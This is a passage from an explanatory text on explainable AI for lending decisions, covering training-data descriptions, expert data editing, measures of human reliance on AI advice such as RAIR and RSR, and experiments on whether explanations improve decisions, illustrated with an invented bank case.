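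Finally, past cases describe real people. Liu and colleagues warn that their tracing tool can expose personal information, and the risk is greater with loan records. An officer in a small town may recognise the hospital employee who borrowed in 2021, seven months into her job, and stopped paying. Before showing a case, the developer can count how many borrowers in the records share all the details on the screen. If fewer than ten do, the screen can give broader descriptions instead, such as "under a year in the job" and "health care". These protect the borrower but also hide details the officer needs to judge how similar the borrower is to the nurse. The conflict is worst for groups with few loans, such as recent arrivals, because their cases are the hardest to disguise and the ones the officer most needs to see.

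## Describing the training data as a whole

If a bank cannot show its loan officer a recent arrival's file because the borrower would be too easy to recognise, it can still tell her how few such files it has, and a dataset description should include that number.

### A description for the loan officer

Developers already write documents of this kind for each other. Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets", in which the creators of a dataset answer standard questions about its composition, collection and intended uses. Anik and Bunt adapted the questions for people who use a finished system. Suppose the bank does the same for its officers, again with invented figures:

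| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How did the bank collect the data? | From the files of 48,000 loans that it granted between 2016 and 2023. |
| Who is in them? | 47,520 loans went to people who had lived in the country for at least five years, and 480 to more recent arrivals. |
| How did the bank label the outcomes? | A loan counts as a default if the borrower fell three months behind within two years. Staff rechecked 500 loans and found 10 with the wrong outcome. |
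| What is missing? | Outcomes for applicants whom the bank declined, and whether a borrower's job was permanent. |
| What is the model for? | Personal loans of up to 25,000. |
| What problems does the bank know of? | Many borrowers had payment holidays in 2020, which may hide some defaults. |

Some of these answers affect how the officer should read any prediction. The nurse wants to repay over four years, but the 62% covers only the first two. The officer can also see that the data contain nothing about permanent contracts, so she should weigh the nurse's contract separately.

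The answer about recent arrivals matters only for some applicants. Even the 480 recent arrivals in the data may be a poor basis for predictions about the nurse. If past officers approved recent arrivals only when their salaries were high, the training data contain almost nobody like him.

The officer's reason for doubt applies whether the model predicts default or repayment. If the model gave another recent arrival an 8% risk of default, she should be just as cautious about approving that loan. For a long-term resident with the nurse's job history and late payments, the description gives her no new reason to doubt the prediction.

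Even with few records of recent arrivals, the model can predict their repayment well from other people's loans if both groups repay for the same reasons. To check, a developer can divide the 48,000 loans into five parts and train five models, each on four of the parts. Each model then predicts the outcomes in the part it did not train on, which gives the bank a fair test on all 480 loans to recent arrivals.

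Suppose the models predict default for 120 of the 480 borrowers, and 48 of those 120 did default. That is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 49%. In the earlier test on 10,000 loans, the black box would have declined 1,800 borrowers, of whom 1,200, or 67%, defaulted. A prediction of default is therefore weaker evidence when the applicant is a recent arrival.

But a 40% risk is still too high. If the bank loses 6,000 on a default and earns 1,500 on a good loan, it breaks even at a risk of 20%. The officer should decline the nurse unless other evidence, such as the permanent contract, brings his risk below 20%.

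### How people judge a system by its training data

Anik and Bunt (2021) ran two studies of how people react to descriptions of training data. After trying infographics and flowcharts in pilots, they settled on a screen with five categories. Each category opens to a list of questions and answers, so users can go straight to what interests them.

In their first study, Anik and Bunt interviewed 17 people, only two of them experts in machine learning, about an early prototype. More than half had not known that machine learning systems can be unfair, and one assumed that computer programs must be fair because computers are accurate. Sixteen thought that the descriptions of the training data could affect their trust in a system, and 14 thought that the prototype covered enough to be useful. Three found the answers too shallow. In response, Anik and Bunt added detail to almost every answer and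 dropped the questions about who created, funded and maintained the dataset, which participants had understood but rated as less useful.

The two experts had more doubts. They expected other people to find the descriptions hard to understand, and one feared that a list of known issues would cause complaints even about a fair system. A bank may share that fear, but if it left out the list, officers would lose some of the most useful information in the description.

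In the second study, 27 people each read descriptions for four imaginary systems. Two of these, for bail decisions and for recognising facial expressions, had training data with obvious problems, such as small samples and an uneven mix of people. The other two, for university admissions and for recognising speakers by voice, had fairly balanced data. After reading each description, participants rated the system. These are the median scores:

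| Judgment (range of the scale) | Balanced data | Data with obvious problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.0 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but the data may not have caused them. The data problems always appeared with the same two systems, and people may be warier of a computer that recommends bail than of one that recognises voices. Even with obvious problems in the data, the median trust score was above 24, the middle of the scale.

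The interviews are better evidence that people used the descriptions. Of the 27 participants, 22 said the contents had affected their trust. The other five trusted the systems more simply because the organisation had provided an explanation, which is a bad reason to trust a system with poor data. Eighteen participants named the demographic information as the most influential part, and twelve said it gave them a clear picture of possible biases.

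Ratings did not differ significantly between experts, people with a technical background and beginners, but each group had only eight to ten people, so the study could have missed a real difference. Six participants said the descriptions were not enough to judge fairness. Three of them, all experts, also wanted to know which factors affected the decisions, so for them a dataset description would work best alongside a model-centric explanation.

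The study measured judgments of trust and fairness, not the accuracy of decisions. Participants did not decide any cases with known outcomes, and there was no comparison group without descriptions.

### When a longer description raises trust

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) came closer to measuring understanding by asking 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system. Some read a description of its training data written as a story, and others read one written as questions and answers. The format affected which points they emphasised and how accurate their criticisms were, so a bank should test the format of a description as well as its contents.

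Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people summary or detailed descriptions with the same core content. People who read the detailed versions reported more trust in the systems, thought the systems were fairer, and felt they understood them better. They found the detailed versions took more effort to read but still preferred them. Letting readers open the details on demand did not reliably reduce the effort.

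This result is a warning for the bank, because the detailed versions described much the same data. If a six-page description of the training data makes officers trust the model more than a one-page description does, it could also make them more willing to follow the model's prediction for a recent arrival, even though its contents are a reason for caution.

Anik and Bunt (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, had already proposed studying such side effects. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, suggest two ways the detailed descriptions may mislead. Readers may overestimate how well they understand a system. They may also read selectively. Some participants paid attention to certain parts and overlooked others, as they might if they were looking for support for a first impression.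 An officer who wants to lend to the nurse might notice the 480 recent arrivals, while one who wants to decline him might notice the 48,000 loans.

The study could not show whether these possible risks lead to harm, because the participants made no decisions with consequences. Anik and Bunt also had trouble measuring real understanding, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same description.

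They recommend a label that states what a description is for. On the bank's screen it might read, "Use this to judge how much experience the bank has with borrowers of this kind. It cannot show whether a prediction is correct." They also recommend giving users a next step, such as inspecting part of the data or referring the case to someone else, but they regard the choice of step as an unsolved design problem because it depends on the user's job. In the nurse's case, the screen could prompt the officer to ask for the nurse's employment contract.

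### Letting experts change the training data

People who find faults in the training data could also help correct them. EXMOS, a 2024 system by Bhattacharya and colleagues, let healthcare experts change the training data of a model that predicted diabetes, retrain the model and see its new accuracy. The original model was right on 80% of test patients. The experts could remove features or exclude patients with extreme values by hand, or choose from a list of problems for the software to correct.

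Seventy experts had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. Each worked with one of three dashboards, all of which contained only global explanations:

| Dashboard | People | What it showed | Manual attempts that raised accuracy | Automated attempts that raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centric | 25 | Unusual values, the distribution of each feature and a data-quality score | 64% | 43% |
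| Model-centric | 27 | The most important features and the main decision rules | 46% | 34% |
| Combined | 18 | All of these | 75% | 59% |

The combined group ended with significantly higher accuracy than either of the others. Its members also spent longer on the dashboard and found the task more demanding, but the groups did not differ measurably in trust or understanding.

The paper reports that 88.8% of people improved the model with the combined dashboard, 59.25% with the data-centric one and 40% with the model-centric one. It has probably switched two of its figures, because 59.25% is 16 out of 27 and 40% is 10 out of 25, but the data-centric group had 25 people and the model-centric group had 27. Either way, the difference in final accuracy between these two groups was not statistically significant.

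Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend combining data-centric and global model-centric explanations because each covers only part of what a person needs. They interviewed another 30 experts, 16 of whom indicated that global model-centric explanations were not enough on their own or gave them nothing to act on. Nurses already had views about which features matter in diabetes. The data-centric panels showed them problems in the data that a feature ranking did not, such as a suspicious number of zeros. A person with both could look for faults in the features that the model relies on most. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest showing a summary first and the details on request, so that the combination doesn't overwhelm people.

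This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment may exaggerate the benefit. Bhattacharya and colleagues randomly assigned 92 people to the dashboards, then excluded 22 who had not finished the tasks or the survey. If the groups began with about 31 people each, the combined dashboard's group lost about 13, compared with about 6 and 4 in the other two. The people who finished with the combined dashboard, which was the busiest, may have been more capable or patient to begin with.

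Some of the improvement may also have been luck. Participants could retrain the model repeatedly and keep the version with the highest test accuracy. If half of all useless changes happened to raise the score, someone who tried four would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that did.

In a 2025 study of how much control experts should have, Bhattacharya and colleagues gave 74 healthcare experts the combined explanations and ten minutes to improve a similar model. Half could change the data only by hand, and half only through automatic corrections. In the manual group, 84% improved the model, compared with 67% in the automated group. Trust did not differ measurably between the groups and did not correlate significantly with the accuracy people achieved.

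Some participants worried that they could damage medical data by changing them incorrectly. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore recommend combining manual and automatic changes, having co-workers approve them, and making mistakes easy to undo. These precautions make sense for a bank too, because a change can improve the overall score while harming a small group. If an officer deleted the 480 loans to recent arrivals as atypical, the bank's overall accuracy would barely change, but the model would have no data left on applicants like the nurse.

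Cleaning the data cannot fill such gaps either. All 768 patients in the EXMOS data were Pima Indian women over 21, so no adjustment could supply evidence about men. The problems Bhattacharya and colleagues list for the quality score include outliers, duplicates and skewed distributions, but not missing groups. A sentence in a dataset description would reveal this gap. To fill its gap, the bank would have to lend to more recent arrivals, including some the model would decline, and wait two years for the outcomes.

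Improving a model is also a different task from deciding a case. The healthcare experts worked on a whole dataset and saw a new accuracy score after every change, whereas the loan officer has one applicant and gets no feedback for years. A better model would help her, but the experiments did not test whether the dashboards help anyone recognise a wrong prediction. They also do not show whether combined explanations help with single decisions.

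### Turning a gap in the data into a warning

An officer who read the dataset description during training may not remember it when the nurse applies. The bank can instead show the relevant fact next to his prediction, as a count of similar training records:

1. Choose three or four fields that officers consider important for comparing borrowers, and divide each into broad bands, such as under and over five years in the country.
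2. Count the training loans that fall into the same bands as the applicant.
3. Leave out one field at a time and count again, to find which one makes the applicant unusual.
4. If the full count is below a set limit, show a warning with both counts and the model's record on that group.

Suppose only 4 of the 48,000 loans went to recent arrivals with less than a year in the job and at least two late payments. Dropping the residence condition raises the count to 610, while dropping either of the other conditions raises it only to about 50. The officer might then see: "The bank has granted 610 loans to people with a similar job and payment history, but only 4 of them to recent arrivals. When the model predicts default for a recent arrival, it is right 40% of the time, compared with 67% for all applicants."

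Using too many fields would make the warning useless. Ten fields with three bands each give 59,049 combinations, more than the bank has loans, so almost every applicant would look rare.

The developer also has to find groups that nobody thought to count. *What is different between these datasets?* (2024) presents tools that compare two datasets and describe the differences in a form people can read. The tools cover tables, text, images and time series. In a simple version of this, the bank could train a small decision tree to tell this year's applications from the training loans. If one branch contains mostly new applications from, say, delivery riders, the bank has found a group to check.

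Before using the warning, the bank should use the predictions from the five-part test to check whether the model does worse on loans that trigger it. If the model is wrong on 25% of loans with a low count and 14% of the rest, the warning helps identify loans the model is more likely to get wrong. If the error rates are the same, the developer should change the fields or drop the warning. Officers also need to know that a high count doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because a thousand similar borrowers may have had very mixed outcomes.

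The evidence that such warnings would improve decisions is indirect. In the 2021 study, two experts said they would look for their own group in the data, including the participant who imagined applying from India. In the EXMOS interviews, 11 of the 30 experts wanted explanations of individual cases as well as global ones, and 6 wanted changes in sample size to stand out. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend a warning when someone's edits remove a large part of the training data, but that would help the person editing the model rather than the person deciding a case.

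The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues come closer to the officer's situation. In those experiments, a warning about a strange apartment removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's coefficients. But most people can see that three bathrooms are odd for one bedroom, while an officer who sees that the bank has made only four similar loans still has to work out what that means for the nurse.

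The bank can test this on its old loans to recent arrivals. In the example above, the model was wrong about 120 of the 480, predicting default for 72 borrowers who repaid and repayment for 48 who defaulted. If officers judge a sample of these loans with the warning and a comparable sample without it, the bank can see whether the warning leads them to overrule more of the wrong predictions in particular, or just more predictions, right and wrong alike.

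## Measuring whether people rely on the model appropriately

The bank can test feature scores, similar cases or any other explanation on old loans, just as it can test a warning about recent arrivals.

### Setting up the experiment

Each officer judges every loan twice, first from the file alone and then after seeing the advice. Researchers who study how people take advice call this a judge-advisor system.

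The bank assigns its officers to three groups at random:

- Officers with no support see only the file. They still answer twice, because some people correct themselves on a second look.
- Officers with AI-only support see the model's prediction before their second answer.
- Officers with explained support see the prediction and the explanation.

The effect of the explanation is the difference between the group that saw the AI's advice with an explanation and the group that saw the advice alone. Schemmer and colleagues had only these two groups, so they could not tell how many answers people would have changed without any advice.

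The bank also needs enough cases in which the model's advice is wrong. If it draws 40 loans at random for each officer, the model will be wrong on about 8. By the proportions in the 100-case table, the officer's initial decision will be right on only about 4 of those, and any measure of how well she resists wrong advice will depend on those few decisions. If the bank picks the 40 loans so that the model is wrong on half of them, it gets about 10 such decisions, but the number of cases in which she is initially wrong and the model is right falls from about 8 to 5.

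Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time in testing. Each participant saw 16 reviews, and the advice was wrong for half of them. The model had classified four fake and four genuine reviews correctly, and four of each incorrectly. "Fake" and "genuine" were therefore equally likely to be wrong, so participants could not use the answer itself as a clue to whether the advice was correct.

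However, final accuracy in such a test is a poor guide to accuracy on the bank's real loans, because someone who always follows the advice scores only 50%. The bank therefore has to measure how often officers follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, then apply those rates to its real mix of cases. This assumes officers would respond the same way to a model that is wrong less often, which is doubtful if they notice how often it errs. Schemmer and colleagues gave feedback only on two practice reviews and did not tell participants how accurate the model was.

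The officers also need a reason to try. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a base payment of 5.83 euros, so a perfect score earned an extra 1.92 euros. A bank should weight the two kinds of error differently, because an officer who earns the same for every correct answer does best to approve anyone whose risk of default is below 50%, while the bank loses money on loans above 20%. Her incentives match the bank's if she loses four points for approving a borrower who defaults and one point for declining a borrower who would have repaid.

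### Agreement, trust ratings and guessing the model's answer

The simplest measure is how often officers agree with the model, but it can be very misleading. In the 100-case table, the officer and the model give the same answer in 70 cases before she sees any advice, so she agrees with it 70% of the time even if she ignores it. Suppose two officers each switch to the model's answer in 15 of the 30 disagreements, so that both agree with it 85% of the time. The first gets 85 cases right if she switches only where the model is right, while the second gets 65 right if she switches in 5 of the cases where it is right and all 10 where it is wrong.

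Trust ratings are a less direct measure of what the bank wants to know. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they trusted an AI system and intended to rely on it explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to give lower ratings, so a high rating may partly reflect a lack of checking. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, two groups reported nearly the same average trust (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), but one switched to correct advice nine percentage points more often. The bank may still want to collect ratings, since officers who dislike a tool may not open it.

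Some researchers instead test whether people can predict the model's answers, assuming that someone who understands a model well enough to do so will also know when to follow it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tested both abilities in an experiment where 274 people identified birds in photographs with an AI's help. People who saw similar training images predicted the AI's wrong answers better than people who saw highlighted features, yet they abandoned more of their own right answers after wrong advice than people given no explanation. The prediction test used only four photographs, but the result agrees with the apartment-price experiments, where the people best at predicting the model's estimates followed it no more closely than others.

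This makes sense because an officer can know that the model will predict default for anyone with a new job and two late payments, but still not know which of those applicants will default.

### Two rates instead of one score

Schemmer and colleagues measure responses to right and wrong advice with two rates:

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

For each case i, CAᵢ is 1 if the person's initial answer was wrong and the advice was right, and CAIRᵢ is 1 if the person also switched to the right answer. IAᵢ is 1 if the person's initial answer was right and the advice was wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if the person also kept the right answer. All four are otherwise 0. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is therefore the share of wrong initial answers that the person corrects when the advice is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right initial answers that the person keeps when the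 advice is wrong.

The bank can use rates from the bird experiment to see how RAIR and RSR combine in the formula for the 100-case table, 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. People who saw only the AI's answer had an average RAIR of 0.411 and an average RSR of 0.888. People who also saw an explanation combining highlighted features with similar images had an average RAIR of 0.504 and an average RSR of 0.727.

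| Rates borrowed from | RAIR | RSR | Score with the bank's cases | Score if the 20 and the 10 changed places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only support | 0.411 | 0.888 | 77.1 | 81.9 |
| Combined explanation | 0.504 | 0.727 | 77.4 | 79.6 |

On the bank's cases, an officer with the second pair of rates gains 1.9 right answers by accepting corrections and loses 1.6 by following wrong advice. The scores are almost the same, although they come from quite different behaviour, and both are below the model's own score of 80. To beat the model, an officer needs a RAIR above 1 − RSR/2, which is 0.556 when the RSR is 0.888.

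The last column assumes the officer is stronger than the model, with 20 cases that only she gets right and 10 that only the model does. She would score 80 alone, more than 80 with the AI-only rates, and slightly less than 80 with the combined explanation's rates. A display that makes no difference at one bank could therefore make decisions worse at another, even if people respond to it in the same way.

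These scores are only an illustration, because the rates come from students and online workers who looked at birds with an AI that was right in 7 of 12 cases. Loan officers may behave differently.

A bank should report the two rates separately, because a single score can hide a failure to catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall score, but people overrode wrong advice and reached the right answer in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

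### Averaging over cases or over people

The formulas for RAIR and RSR pool everyone's cases, so they give more weight to people who have more of the cases being counted. Suppose that Ruth begins wrong in 4 cases where the model is right and switches in 1 of them, while Tom, a weaker judge of loans, begins wrong in 16 such cases and switches in 12. Ruth's RAIR is 25% and Tom's is 75%, so the average of their rates is 50%. Pooling their cases gives 13/20, or 65%, because Tom's rate counts four times as much as Ruth's.

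Casolin and colleagues point out that pooling gives too much weight to weak participants in RAIR and to strong ones in RSR, since people whose first answers are often right contribute more cases to RSR. They therefore calculate both rates for each participant and then average each rate across participants.

This creates a new problem when a participant has no relevant cases, for example because all their first answers matched the AI's. The rate is then 0/0, and Casolin and colleagues set it to 50%, which they regard as neither appropriate nor inappropriate. That choice can distort the results. If 50 officers have an average RSR of 90% and another 10 have no relevant cases, filling in 50% for those 10 lowers the group's average to 83%, although nobody behaved any worse. The bank could leave such officers out of the average and report how many there were.

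Rates for individual participants are also noisy when there are few cases. The AI got 5 of the 12 photographs wrong, and people's initial answers were right about 60% of the time, so each participant's RSR was based on roughly three decisions.

The bank should average over officers if it wants to learn how an explanation affects a typical officer, and pool the cases if it wants to predict how many loans the whole team will judge correctly. Pooling suits the second purpose because each of Tom's mistakes counts as much as one of Ruth's, and he makes more of them. The formula for the team's score is exact only with pooled rates, which is another reason to treat the scores of 77.1 and 77.4 as an illustration.

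### Following good odds and getting a bad result

RAIR and RSR grade each decision by how it turned out. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues against it with an example from lending. Two loan applications are identical and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. Judged by outcome, the loan officer was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong to follow it in the other, although she could not have predicted from the applications which borrower would default.

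They propose to grade the strategy instead. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if a person follows the AI whenever it is expected to do better than the person would. Following a more accurate AI can then be sensible even when the AI is wrong.

The two standards can differ widely, as in the example of the 100 applications. If the officer can't tell which disagreements she is right about, siding with the model in all 30 gives her the highest expected score. Her RAIR is then 1 and her RSR is 0. Judged by outcome, she over-relies in every case where she could have corrected the model, even though she chose the best strategy available to her.

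If she also knows who has a permanent contract, she should follow the model in a disagreement only when the applicant doesn't have one. Her RAIR is then 18/20, or 0.9, and her RSR is 8/10, or 0.8. Nobody with the same information could expect a higher total, so the bank should not aim for a rate of 1.

Fok and Weld's second objection is that good outcome-graded reliance can accompany poor decisions. They imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell when it is right. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise use their own, so Avery gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right and Blake gets 55%. Their reliance is equally good by outcome, and the difference in accuracy comes entirely from their own skill. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers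 should focus on the human-AI team's overall performance.

Strategy-grading is fairer to a single officer, because she can't know how a loan will turn out when she decides. But the bank has to estimate how likely she and the model each are to be right, and those estimates depend on what it assumes she knows. If she knows only the model's general record, she should always follow the model, but if she also has a record for applicants with permanent contracts, she should sometimes overrule it. Outcome-grading needs no such estimates, so RAIR and RSR are still useful for comparing groups of officers who judge the same loans.

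### Following the model too often, or in the wrong cases

An officer can lose accuracy because she follows the model too often or too seldom, or because she follows it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two with four scores:

- R₀ is the better of two fixed policies, always following the model or always following the person. In the 100 cases it is 80.
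- R is the best expected score for someone who sees the case and both answers and has to choose one of them. If the permanent contract is the only extra clue, it is 86.
- Rᵐ is the best expected score for the same ideal decision-maker if she has to follow the model exactly as often as the real person did when the two disagreed.
- B is the real person's score.

Reliance loss, the loss from following the model at the wrong rate, is (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀). Discrimination loss, the loss from following it in the wrong cases, is (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀). Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a multiple of what the pair could gain over the better policy.

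Here are two invented officers, with the losses left in points:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she follows the model | 15 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Cases in which this is the right choice | 11 | 13 |
| Her score (B) | 77 | 76 |
| Best score at that rate (Rᵐ) | 82 | 86 |
| Lost by following at the wrong rate | 4 | 0 |
| Lost by choosing the wrong cases | 5 | 10 |

Officer A would get the best score at her rate by following the model in 15 of the 20 disagreements over applicants without a permanent contract. The model is right in nine out of ten of these disagreements, so she can expect 13.5 right answers from the 15 where she follows it and 0.5 from the five where she keeps her own answer. She can expect another 8 from the disagreements over applicants with permanent contracts. Adding the 60 cases that both get right gives an expected score of 82.

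Officer B follows the model exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but she does no better than if she had picked the 20 cases at random. Telling her to trust it more, or less, would not fix this. She needs something that helps her tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones, such as a reminder to check the contract.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to rely too much on the AI. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but Guo and colleagues calculate that this lowered their performance very little, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

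In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgments would barely have improved on the AI alone, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance. A bank can check whether it faces the same problem before recruiting participants by calculating R − R₀ from its officers' past decisions.

The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), compared the two-step design with showing the AI's recommendation from the start. People predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who first answered alone lost less from following the AI too often or too rarely, but slightly more from following it in the wrong cases. Asking for a first answer can therefore change the behaviour that the bank is trying to measure. If officers will normally see the prediction together with the file,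 the bank should add a group that sees both together. It cannot calculate RAIR or RSR for that group, but it can compare final accuracy.

R is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with hotel reviews, because the data contain no second case from which to estimate how often the AI is right in such situations. In their main figures, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker knows the outcome of every unique case, which makes R too high and can exaggerate the loss from poor discrimination. They report that their conclusions also held when they grouped similar cases, which gives a lower estimate of R. A bank should use grouped cases from the start and test the groups on loans it did not use to form them.

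The method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, but an officer who responds to a doubtful prediction by lending 9,000 instead of 15,000 has chosen neither.

### What researchers measure in practice

The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026 had no common measure. These are the most frequent ones:

| Measure | Experiments out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
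| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| How often people agreed with the AI | 8 |
| How often people changed their answer after the advice | 8 |
| Accuracy in cases where the first answer differed from the advice | 5 |

Over-reliance and RSR can give conflicting impressions of the same person. About half of the experiments use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which anyone whose final answer matches wrong advice has over-relied. By this measure, an officer who ignores the model in all of the 100 cases can still be counted as over-relying. The model is wrong in 20 of them, and if she made the same mistake in 10 of those before she saw its advice, her over-reliance rate is 50%, while her RSR is a perfect 1.

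Two of the experiments use odds ratios, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure whether an AI dominates its users' decisions, helpfully or harmfully. One divides the odds that a person rejects correct advice by the odds that the person accepts it. This ratio falls below 1 exactly when RAIR rises above 0.5, but it is not equivalent to RAIR, as Casolin and colleagues assume, because it also depends on the total number of cases. In a test of 100 cases, an officer who accepts 12 of 20 useful corrections gets a ratio of 0.64, and one who accepts 6 of 10 gets 0.65, although both have a RAIR of 0.6. RAIR is easier to interpret and leaves out nothing important.

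The two-step design, in which people decide before and after seeing the advice, has become standard, and 20 of the 22 experiments used it. The choice of participants is a bigger weakness. Twenty experiments tested lay people, often online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Even if the measures are sound, the results may not apply to experienced loan officers who have used a model for years.

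### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Experiments with real officers are slow and expensive, so a bank might want to test its explanations on a language model first. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested this approach with 14 models that accept both text and images. It adapted five earlier studies of people, one of them about reliance, and checked whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results.

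In the reliance study, people predicted incomes from a few personal facts. They did best with an AI's advice and similar past cases, worse with no AI, and worst with the AI's advice and feature scores. Fourteen language models each answered 16 questions in each of 26 rounds under the same three conditions. Four reproduced the human order of conditions exactly. The rank correlation with the human order was positive for all 14 and averaged 0.67.

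The positive correlations for all 14 models are weaker evidence than they seem. Three conditions have only six possible orders, and three of those correlate positively with the human order, so a model that ordered the conditions at random would pass half the time. The models also probably make similar mistakes, since many come from the same companies and have learned from similar text, so 14 passes are less impressive than they would be from independent models. The 95% interval was entirely above zero for only eight of the models.

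A bank also can't use this ranking to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction, because the control condition had no AI advice. Kenny and colleagues compared only accuracy, not whether the models accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice at the same rates as people. In a second version of the task, which used written biographies, the models did so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers.

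Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to tests with people, and say it works best when the explanations differ greatly. A bank could use it to drop the least promising of several designs before testing the rest with officers. The method wouldn't show whether the best design would help with the nurse's application, because a language model that has read only his file has no information about local hospitals or permanent contracts to weigh against the prediction from the bank's model.

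## Whether explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction alone

To find out what explanations add, researchers have to compare explained support with AI-only support, since the prediction alone can improve decisions.

### An early test with a prediction-only group

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 online workers judge 50 cases each. Half of them predicted from the COMPAS data whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether someone had a high income. In each half, a third of the workers had no AI support, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was an if-then rule whose conditions were meant to determine the AI's prediction, regardless of other facts about the person. The AI was right in about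 69% of the COMPAS cases and 84% of the income cases.

In the income task, people who saw a prediction with an explanation were significantly more accurate than people who saw neither, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. In the COMPAS task, none of the groups differed significantly. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

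People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but the explanations did not measurably improve that ability. Of the 200 people who had the AI's help, 14 were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. With 50 people per group and the observed spread in accuracy, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

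### Why earlier gains could come from agreement alone

Several earlier studies had reported that people became more accurate with an AI that explained its predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected such studies and found that the AI alone had done better than the people it was helping. These are four of their examples:

| Task | People alone | People with the AI | AI alone |
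|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting someone's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging the fat content of food (accuracy) | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Predicting dangerously low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Gains like these don't require any ability to tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a person alone has accuracy P, the model has accuracy M, and the person switches to the model's answer in a randomly chosen share s of their disagreements. Her expected accuracy is then

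P + s × (M − P).

In the hotel-review task, someone who switched to the model's prediction in a random 65% or so of disagreements would score 74.6%, the same as the people in the experiment. An explanation that raised the switching rate from 50% to 65% would add more than five points, even if it didn't help people tell which predictions were right. But if the person and the model are equally accurate, random switching doesn't improve the score.

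Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each group.

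The control group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. The loan officer without an explanation layer is in a similar situation, because she already sees the 62%. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was highlighting on the words or phrases that supported the predicted answer and, in some groups, also on those that supported the alternative. For the law questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences, which the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote themselves.

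On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, people with the prediction and confidence 89%, and people who also saw highlights for the predicted answer 88%. People who saw only the prediction and confidence achieved complementary performance on this task and the other two, and adding an explanation of any kind did not significantly raise accuracy in any task. Accuracy on the beer reviews varied little between people, so the experiment would probably have detected a gain of three points. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a useful benefit from explanations than the COMPAS and income experiment.

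The average combined two opposite effects on the beer reviews and law questions, where explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw these explanations did about five points better than the control group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes there were obvious enough that people learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, but loan officers don't get this feedback after every decision.

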